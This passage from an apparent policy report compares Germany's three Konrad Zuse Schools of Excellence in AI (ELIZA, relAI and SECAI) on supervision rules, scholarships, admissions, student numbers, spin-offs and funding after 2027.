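Stefan Roth of TU Darmstadt directs the school, and an office there handles the administration. The DAAD counts 48 academic fellows, 35 of whom are also ELLIS fellows. ELLIS gave the same figures in May 2022, so they may date from the school's start. The DAAD's list of industry partners also looks old, since it includes "Facebook", which renamed itself Meta in 2021. It also names Amazon, Bosch, Google, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens and Volkswagen.

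ELIZA has the strictest published supervision rules of the three schools. Every funded doctoral student must have a second supervisor at a different ELIZA site, who can be an academic or an industrial fellow. ELLIS Unit Freiburg sets out the conditions:

- The student and the supervisors sign a supervision agreement.
- They are in contact at least every two months.
- They make two visits in person each year.
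- The student spends six to twelve months at the second supervisor's site.

Over a three-year contract, that means at least eighteen contacts and six visits, and the long stay takes up a sixth to a third of the student's time. The model closely resembles the academic track at ELLIS, where the two advisers must work in different European countries and the student spends at least six months with the second, according to ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program Details*. ELIZA has a similar arrangement within Germany.

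The rules for master's students are looser. Roth told the DAAD in 2022 that all of ELIZA's master's and doctoral students would have two supervisors at different sites. But ELLIS Unit Freiburg and TU Darmstadt's page on the school both describe a second supervisor as optional, though encouraged, for master's students. The looser rule makes sense because two years leave little time to work closely with a second group.

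### What distance adds and what it costs

Roth saw the spread of ELIZA's partners as its main strength, because the school can draw on leading machine-learning researchers from across the country. He argued that two supervisors give a student much more intensive discussion than one, and that research benefits when people from different academic settings work together. He also called linking fourteen institutions in seven cities a challenge. His answer was to rotate events among the cities and build a strong administrative team in Darmstadt.

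relAI offers part of the benefit he described, since its doctoral candidates also have several supervisors and do not have to move to see them. ELIZA can add a wider choice of specialists and several months inside another research group. For example, a student of robot learning in Darmstadt could work with a computer-vision group in Freiburg and learn how that group chooses problems and runs experiments.

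Moving between cities takes time and disrupts students' lives. A student who has just come to Germany from abroad may have to move again within three years, which is hardest for those with children or a working partner. ELIZA offers help with relocation, but this does not solve the problem of a partner's job.

ELIZA is also thinly spread. Its 48 fellows average about seven per city, while relAI has 33 in and around Munich. Students at a small ELIZA site may therefore meet few other members of the school from week to week, and the joint events matter more to them than to students in Munich. Even if ELIZA received the maximum of €3 million a year, each city's share would average less than €430,000 before any central costs.

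relAI's compact form has the opposite weakness. Students can meet easily, but the fellows come from only two universities, so the school depends more on its outside partners for different approaches. Nil Ayday, a relAI doctoral student and student representative, told Lüber (2026), in *Deep tech needs deep thinking*, that the community across universities and disciplines was an ideal environment. The DAAD chose Ayday to present the school, so this is not independent evidence, but it does suggest that two universities can offer a good deal of variety.

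SECAI gains most from the range of its subjects. Krötzsch told TU Dresden that the school wanted to bring together people who study AI "from completely different perspectives". Its engineers, logicians, lawyers and doctors probably find each other's vocabulary a bigger obstacle than travel between the two cities. In the DAAD's *Zuse Schools fördern KI-Toptalente* (2022), he said that the funding allowed more flexibility than narrowly defined research projects usually do. SECAI's looser rules suit that aim, but they give students less assurance of regular contact with the other city than ELIZA's rules do.

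It is hard to say which form produces better supervision, because the DAAD reports the programme's results as internships, start-ups and publications, none of which measures how well students were supervised.

### TUM's two roles and the joint meetings

TUM leads relAI and is an ordinary partner in ELIZA, as its Munich site. LMU belongs only to relAI. For doctoral students at TUM, an ELIZA post requires a second supervisor and a long stay in another city, while a relAI post does not.

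Günnemann expected TUM's double membership to help the schools cooperate, since relAI's researchers already worked closely with their ELIZA colleagues in Munich. He told the DAAD that he had wanted to work with both other schools since the application phase, for instance on workshops or fairs, but he thought the main purpose of cooperation was to make the schools better known internationally. Roth considered ELIZA's network fully competitive in quality, but said it often lacked visibility beside the much larger numbers of researchers in North America and Asia.

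The schools have met regularly since their joint launch in Bonn in September 2022. TU Dresden hosted them on 26 October 2023. Researchers and students presented results, and the panel included speakers from all three schools and the chipmaker Infineon. TU Dresden's *Celebrating Excellence in AI* (2023) reports that Krötzsch said there that the schools "need to work together" if German AI research and teaching were to keep up. Another joint event followed in autumn 2024, and ELIZA hosted a meeting in Darmstadt from 28 to 30 October 2025, according to ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *Connecting Minds, Shaping the Future* (2025).

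These meetings introduce students to people they would not meet at their own school, but the cooperation is modest. Each school has its own fellows, curriculum and application process, and the DAAD does not describe any joint supervision between them. Closer contact seems to depend on individual invitations, such as the one that brought Frank Fitzek of TU Dresden to relAI's symposium in Munich in November 2025.

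## Recruiting and keeping international students: offers, admissions and results

Stefan Roth, ELIZA's director, told the DAAD in 2022 that Germany loses gifted bachelor's graduates from abroad to the top institutions in North America. He explained that students in Germany usually start a doctorate only after a master's degree, whereas universities in the United States and Canada also admit people with only a bachelor's. A graduate from India or Brazil can therefore begin a doctorate in Toronto, but in Darmstadt would first have to find and finance a master's course.

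Roth was also worried about researchers leaving after their training. Many of Germany's best go straight from university labs to large internet companies based outside Europe. He partly blamed German companies, which tend to steer joint projects towards product development. In Silicon Valley, companies and universities publish research together, which suits the many AI experts who want to keep writing papers. The Zuse Schools have a detailed plan for attracting bachelor's graduates, but much less to counter the appeal of foreign employers.

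### From a bachelor's degree to a doctorate

The schools keep the master's degree as a step and pay students while they complete it. A master's student currently receives up to €992 a month for up to two years, according to the DAAD, or at most €23,808. The DAAD also says the schools' programmes charge no tuition fees.

At ELIZA, students with the research-oriented scholarship join a fellow's research group during their master's and take part in its work throughout. Those who do excellent work can then move directly into a doctoral post for up to three years. The university employs them on grade E13 of the TV-L, the collective pay agreement for staff of the German states, with social benefits and travel grants. The posts are full-time, according to ELLIS Unit Freiburg.

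This route still has a disadvantage compared with North America, where students who enter a doctoral programme after a bachelor's degree have a doctoral place from the first day. A Zuse scholarship holder has only the prospect of one. ELIZA partly closes this gap. Its research-oriented students can use the host university's fast-track rules, and according to TU Darmstadt, the ELLIS application form accepts people without a master's degree. But the university that awards the doctorate still applies its own admission rules, which ELIZA cannot waive.

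The competition has also changed since Roth's interview. The DAAD's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, describes tighter US visa policy for international students and growing interest in Germany among researchers in the United States. This should help the schools, but it also makes their effect harder to measure, because applications could rise even if the scholarships made no difference.

### What the scholarship covers

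SECAI may pay slightly less than the other two schools. ELIZA pays the official DAAD rates, and relAI offered up to €992 a month in its 2026 call. SECAI's scholarship regulations (SECAI, 2022) set the rate at €934 a month, and Leipzig University's *SECAI Scholarships for Master Students in AI* gives the same amount. Opportunities for Youth (2026), a listings site, still advertised €934 in May 2026, but it may have copied an old page. The DAAD's figure for all three schools is "up to" €992, so SECAI may have kept the old rate. If so, the difference would be €1,392 over two years.

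Under the regulations, SECAI's students must use the scholarship to pay for their own insurance and any study fees. If they earn more than €520 a month before tax, SECAI may deduct the excess, so a student with an €800 job could lose €280 of the scholarship. Foreign students who stay longer than six months may receive €276 for a spouse without other support and €219 for each of their first two children, if they have no claim to German child benefit. A student with a spouse and two children could receive €1,648 a month in total, which makes the offer more realistic for people with families.

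Joybrato Mukherjee, president of the DAAD, said in its annual report that scholarship rates for foreign students and doctoral candidates had risen by 34% in ten years without a matching increase in funds. With a fixed budget, the schools also have to choose between raising scholarships and funding more students.

### Whom each school admits

relAI's master's applicants have to apply twice, once to relAI for the scholarship and once to TUM or LMU for a place on a degree course. They need an excellent first degree in computer science, mathematics, engineering, natural sciences or a related subject, and English at level C1, the second-highest on the European scale. Afroscientric's *PhD Positions in Reliable AI* (2025), a repost of relAI's rules, puts most of the universities' own deadlines at the end of May. relAI's scholarship deadline in 2026 was 15 June, according to EthioScholarship's *Konrad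 Zuse School of Excellence relAI Scholarship 2027 in Germany (Funded)* (2026). A student who first heard of relAI in June had therefore probably missed the chance to start that autumn, unless already enrolled.

In the 2025 round, relAI planned to start notifying successful applicants in August and to notify some people on the waiting list only in September. That is late for someone who still needs a visa and a room in Munich before the winter semester.

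Applicants for a doctorate at relAI name two fellows they would like as supervisors, explain each choice in up to 1,000 characters, and give two referees. For the latest completed round, relAI set a deadline of 13 January 2026 and scheduled interviews for February, decisions for March and the first contracts from April. Candidates enrol at whichever of the two universities their supervising fellow works at, as EuroTech Universities explained for the first doctoral call.

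ELIZA has two kinds of master's scholarship. One is research-oriented, for students aiming for a doctorate in AI. The other is for students from underrepresented groups, who can join a research group but do not have to. TU Darmstadt defines underrepresented groups broadly, for example by gender, sexual orientation or nationality, and wants to reach people who would otherwise find it difficult to study in Germany. In Freiburg, the local fellows review applications and make a recommendation to ELIZA's scholarship committee. The University of Freiburg's *Applications Open* announced a 2026 deadline in late April.

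Doctoral applicants to ELIZA usually apply through the ELLIS doctoral programme, which had recently drawn nearly 2,000 applications when Roth spoke to the DAAD. Both prospective supervisors interview the candidate. Through ELLIS, ELIZA reaches many applicants who may never have heard of it, but they face much stronger competition than the school would attract under its own name.

SECAI has the clearest minimum requirement. Its application form asks for an average of 1.7 or better on the German scale, where 1.0 is the best grade and 4.0 the lowest pass. The form asks for the best possible grade and the lowest pass in the applicant's own system, which are the inputs of a formula that German universities commonly use to convert foreign grades:

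German grade = 1 + 3 × (best grade − applicant's grade) / (best grade − lowest pass)

Under this formula, a student from a university with a top grade of 4.0 and a pass mark of 2.0 would need an average of about 3.53. On a ten-point scale with a pass mark of 4, the minimum would be 8.6. The rule is simple, but it treats equal converted grades as equal achievements, even if one university marks much more strictly than another.

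SECAI may make exceptions to the rule for adverse personal circumstances, and its fellows also consider an applicant's projects, motivation and interview performance. Applicants can describe special circumstances, such as being a refugee of war or belonging to a marginalised group. Unlike ELIZA, SECAI weighs these circumstances within a single competition, in which academic merit counts most.

SECAI also accepts the widest range of subjects. Besides computer science, data science and bioinformatics, it lists nanoelectronics, psychology and legal studies with a focus on AI. Its application form includes an early deadline of 19 April for a master's in intellectual property and data law. Students on other courses can apply by 19 May for a chance of an early decision, or by 30 June at the latest. A law graduate would have more trouble getting into relAI, whose rules specify a technical or scientific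 degree, even though its theme includes responsibility.

### Student numbers and graduates

By the end of 2025, 288 master's students and 130 doctoral candidates from about 60 countries had benefited from the programme, according to the DAAD. These are running totals since 2022, so the number enrolled at any one time is smaller. The DAAD's annual report does not break the totals down by school or show whether they include members funded mainly from elsewhere.

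Figures for the individual schools are older and harder to compare. TUM reported that relAI had eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates in July 2023, and could offer 15 master's places and 10 doctoral posts a year. If relAI filled them all, it would have about 30 funded students at each level once the programme was fully running, but the actual numbers may be lower.

SECAI had 31 doctoral students and clinician scientists in 2024 and awarded over 80 scholarships, according to TU Dresden's *SECAI celebrates its 3rd anniversary* (2025). Some of these may have provided less than two years of funding, because SECAI's regulations also allow scholarships for a single thesis project or a short visit. Three exchange students from South Africa came to Dresden that summer. ELIZA is the hardest of the three schools to judge, because the DAAD's descriptions emphasise its fellows and their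 prizes and give no comparable number of students.

The figure of 60 countries shows that the schools recruit widely, but not whether they meet the DAAD's 50% target for recruits from abroad, since a group drawn from 60 countries could still be mostly German. Even a high foreign share would need to be compared with the share before the schools started, because at least some of the host groups were already very international. In 2022, when ELIZA had barely started, Roth had only one German doctoral student in his department.

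Few people have had time to finish. A doctoral candidate who began a three-year post in late 2022 would not have finished before late 2025, so the small number of graduates is not a sign of a high dropout rate. SECAI's first two graduates, Carolin Schimmelpfennig and Gregory Veldhuizen, completed their training in 2024. Master's students from the first intake could have graduated that year, but the DAAD's annual report does not give the number of graduates, their first jobs or the countries where they now live.

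Individual stories published by the DAAD fill part of this gap. Lüber reports that Mohamed Afham, from Sri Lanka, worked at Meta in the United States after a bachelor's degree, then chose a master's at TU Darmstadt over staying in Silicon Valley. Nil Ayday came from Turkey for a master's and stayed at relAI for a doctorate. Ayday told the DAAD that relAI's first cohort had twelve master's students from all over the world. Tim Langer searched for doctoral posts worldwide before choosing SECAI.

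These cases show that the schools can compete for people who have other options, and Ayday took the path the programme was designed to create. But the DAAD chose the cases for publicity, and all three people were still at their schools when it presented them, so the cases do not show where graduates go. BMW's statement on the DAAD's website that the schools motivate talented people to stay does not show this either, since BMW is a relAI partner and offers no figures.

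The DAAD is able to track where graduates work. In the same annual report, it writes that most alumni of Leadership for Syria, a scholarship programme that began in 2015, now work in Germany. Syrian graduates had strong reasons not to return home, so their record doesn't predict what AI researchers will do. Whether international students stay also matters financially. A study by the German Economic Institute for the DAAD found that educating them pays off several times over if they do, through higher tax revenue and economic growth.

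It would help to distinguish where graduates live from the nationality of their employer. An ELIZA graduate who joins Google's Munich office has stayed in Germany but would still be an example of Roth's worry about non-European companies. ELIZA counts Google and Amazon among its partners, so its internships may strengthen links with the employers Roth had in mind. Stephan Günnemann of relAI described success differently, without saying that graduates should work in Germany. He told the DAAD that he hoped they would work at top companies or become professors at good universities, and later support the school through an alumni network.

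### Start-ups

New companies are a more visible way of keeping people in a region. TU Dresden lists three spin-offs from SECAI's surroundings since the school began:

- Soron Systems develops autonomous navigation for mobile robots and drones.
- StratifAI builds models that combine several kinds of data to help doctors predict how a cancer will progress.
- AI-DT uses AI to speed up the design of proteins.

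SECAI helps founders by working with start-up programmes in Dresden and Leipzig. The DAAD names a fourth start-up, SpiNNcloud, which sells the SpiNNaker2 chip and employs Langer while he works on his doctorate. TU Dresden does not count it among the three start-ups, perhaps because the chip has a much longer history than the school. "From the SECAI environment" is a loose description, and TU Dresden does not report how many people the companies employ or whether their founders held SECAI posts. Three start-ups in three years is still a good result for a school of this size, if SECAI had a real part in them.

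### The 2025 evaluation and funding after 2027

The agency IMAP visited SECAI with external experts on 1 July 2025 to evaluate the programme's effectiveness and sustainability. Students, doctoral candidates and professors presented their work. TU Dresden reported on the visit two days later but gave no findings. The DAAD's annual report, published the following spring, calls the schools' interim results impressive. As evidence, it cites the number of students, more than 400 publications and 45 industry partners, but not the evaluation. These figures do not show whether graduates stayed in Germany.

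The evaluation matters because the present funding ends in December 2027, and the DAAD's description of the programme does not mention a successor. The programme is designed to fund students continuously through two years of a master's and three years of a doctorate. Only the first intake can complete both at normal speed within the grant. A student who entered in autumn 2022 could finish in autumn 2027, but one who entered a year later would need until autumn 2028.

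A three-year relAI contract that began in April 2026 runs until March 2029, fifteen months past the end of the grant. relAI expected to open its next doctoral call in December 2026 for posts starting in 2027, according to CoursMOOC's *Technical University of Munich (TUM) AI Scholarship (2026)*. Three-year contracts from that round would need at least two years of funding from another source.

relAI's admission rules do not explain who would pay. The universities could use their own budgets, or supervisors could move candidates onto other research grants, which already pay relAI's associated doctoral candidates. The ministry could also extend the programme. Applicants for posts in 2027 should ask whether the contract covers the full three years and who guarantees it. Master's students have less protection, because relAI and SECAI can both award shorter scholarships if their budgets require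 it.

The DAAD closed 13 programmes in 2025, mostly ones with a regional focus or a narrow subject, and now favours those with a broad international reach. The Zuse Schools have a narrow subject, but they recruit worldwide and the research ministry funds them. The closures are therefore better evidence of a difficult funding climate in general than of what will happen to the schools.

### The schools beside larger networks and newer schemes

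The programme is small even for German AI training. IMPRS-IS, a doctoral school for intelligent systems in Tübingen and Stuttgart, has more than 300 doctoral researchers from over 45 nationalities and over 150 graduates. Its current doctoral researchers number more than twice the total that all three Zuse Schools had supported by the end of 2025. ELLIS counted 578 doctoral students and postdocs across 42 European units in 2025. Some people may belong to more than one of these groups, since Tübingen is also an ELIZA site.

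The schools could hardly change the national balance of AI talent by themselves with 130 doctoral candidates in more than three years. The net outflow of AI experts reported in 2019 predates the schools, so it cannot be used to judge them. A fair test would compare their graduates with similar students in the same departments who had no Zuse funding. If a larger share of the Zuse graduates were still working in Germany a few years later, there would be a strong case for the programme even at its present size.

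Other schemes support people at different stages. The DAAD's FIT programme pays universities to prepare international students for the German job market, closer to when graduates decide whether to leave. A new pilot by the DAAD and the private Dieter Schwarz Foundation brings in people who have already finished their training. It is meant to support up to 70 international postdocs and other early-career researchers a year for three years, through research stays, short visits and networking at a campus in Heilbronn, according to ResearchConnect's *Pre-Announcement*. Applications were due to open on 1 May 2026.

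At full capacity, the Heilbronn pilot would reach 210 researchers in three years, compared with the 418 students and doctoral candidates at the Zuse Schools by the end of 2025. But a short visit requires far less commitment than a degree. A Zuse student may spend five years in Germany, learn the language and build a network of colleagues, while a visiting postdoc can return to a job abroad after a few weeks. The pilot could bring experienced researchers to Germany sooner because it doesn't have to wait for them to complete a master's and a doctorate, but it depends more heavily on someone offering them a permanent job.
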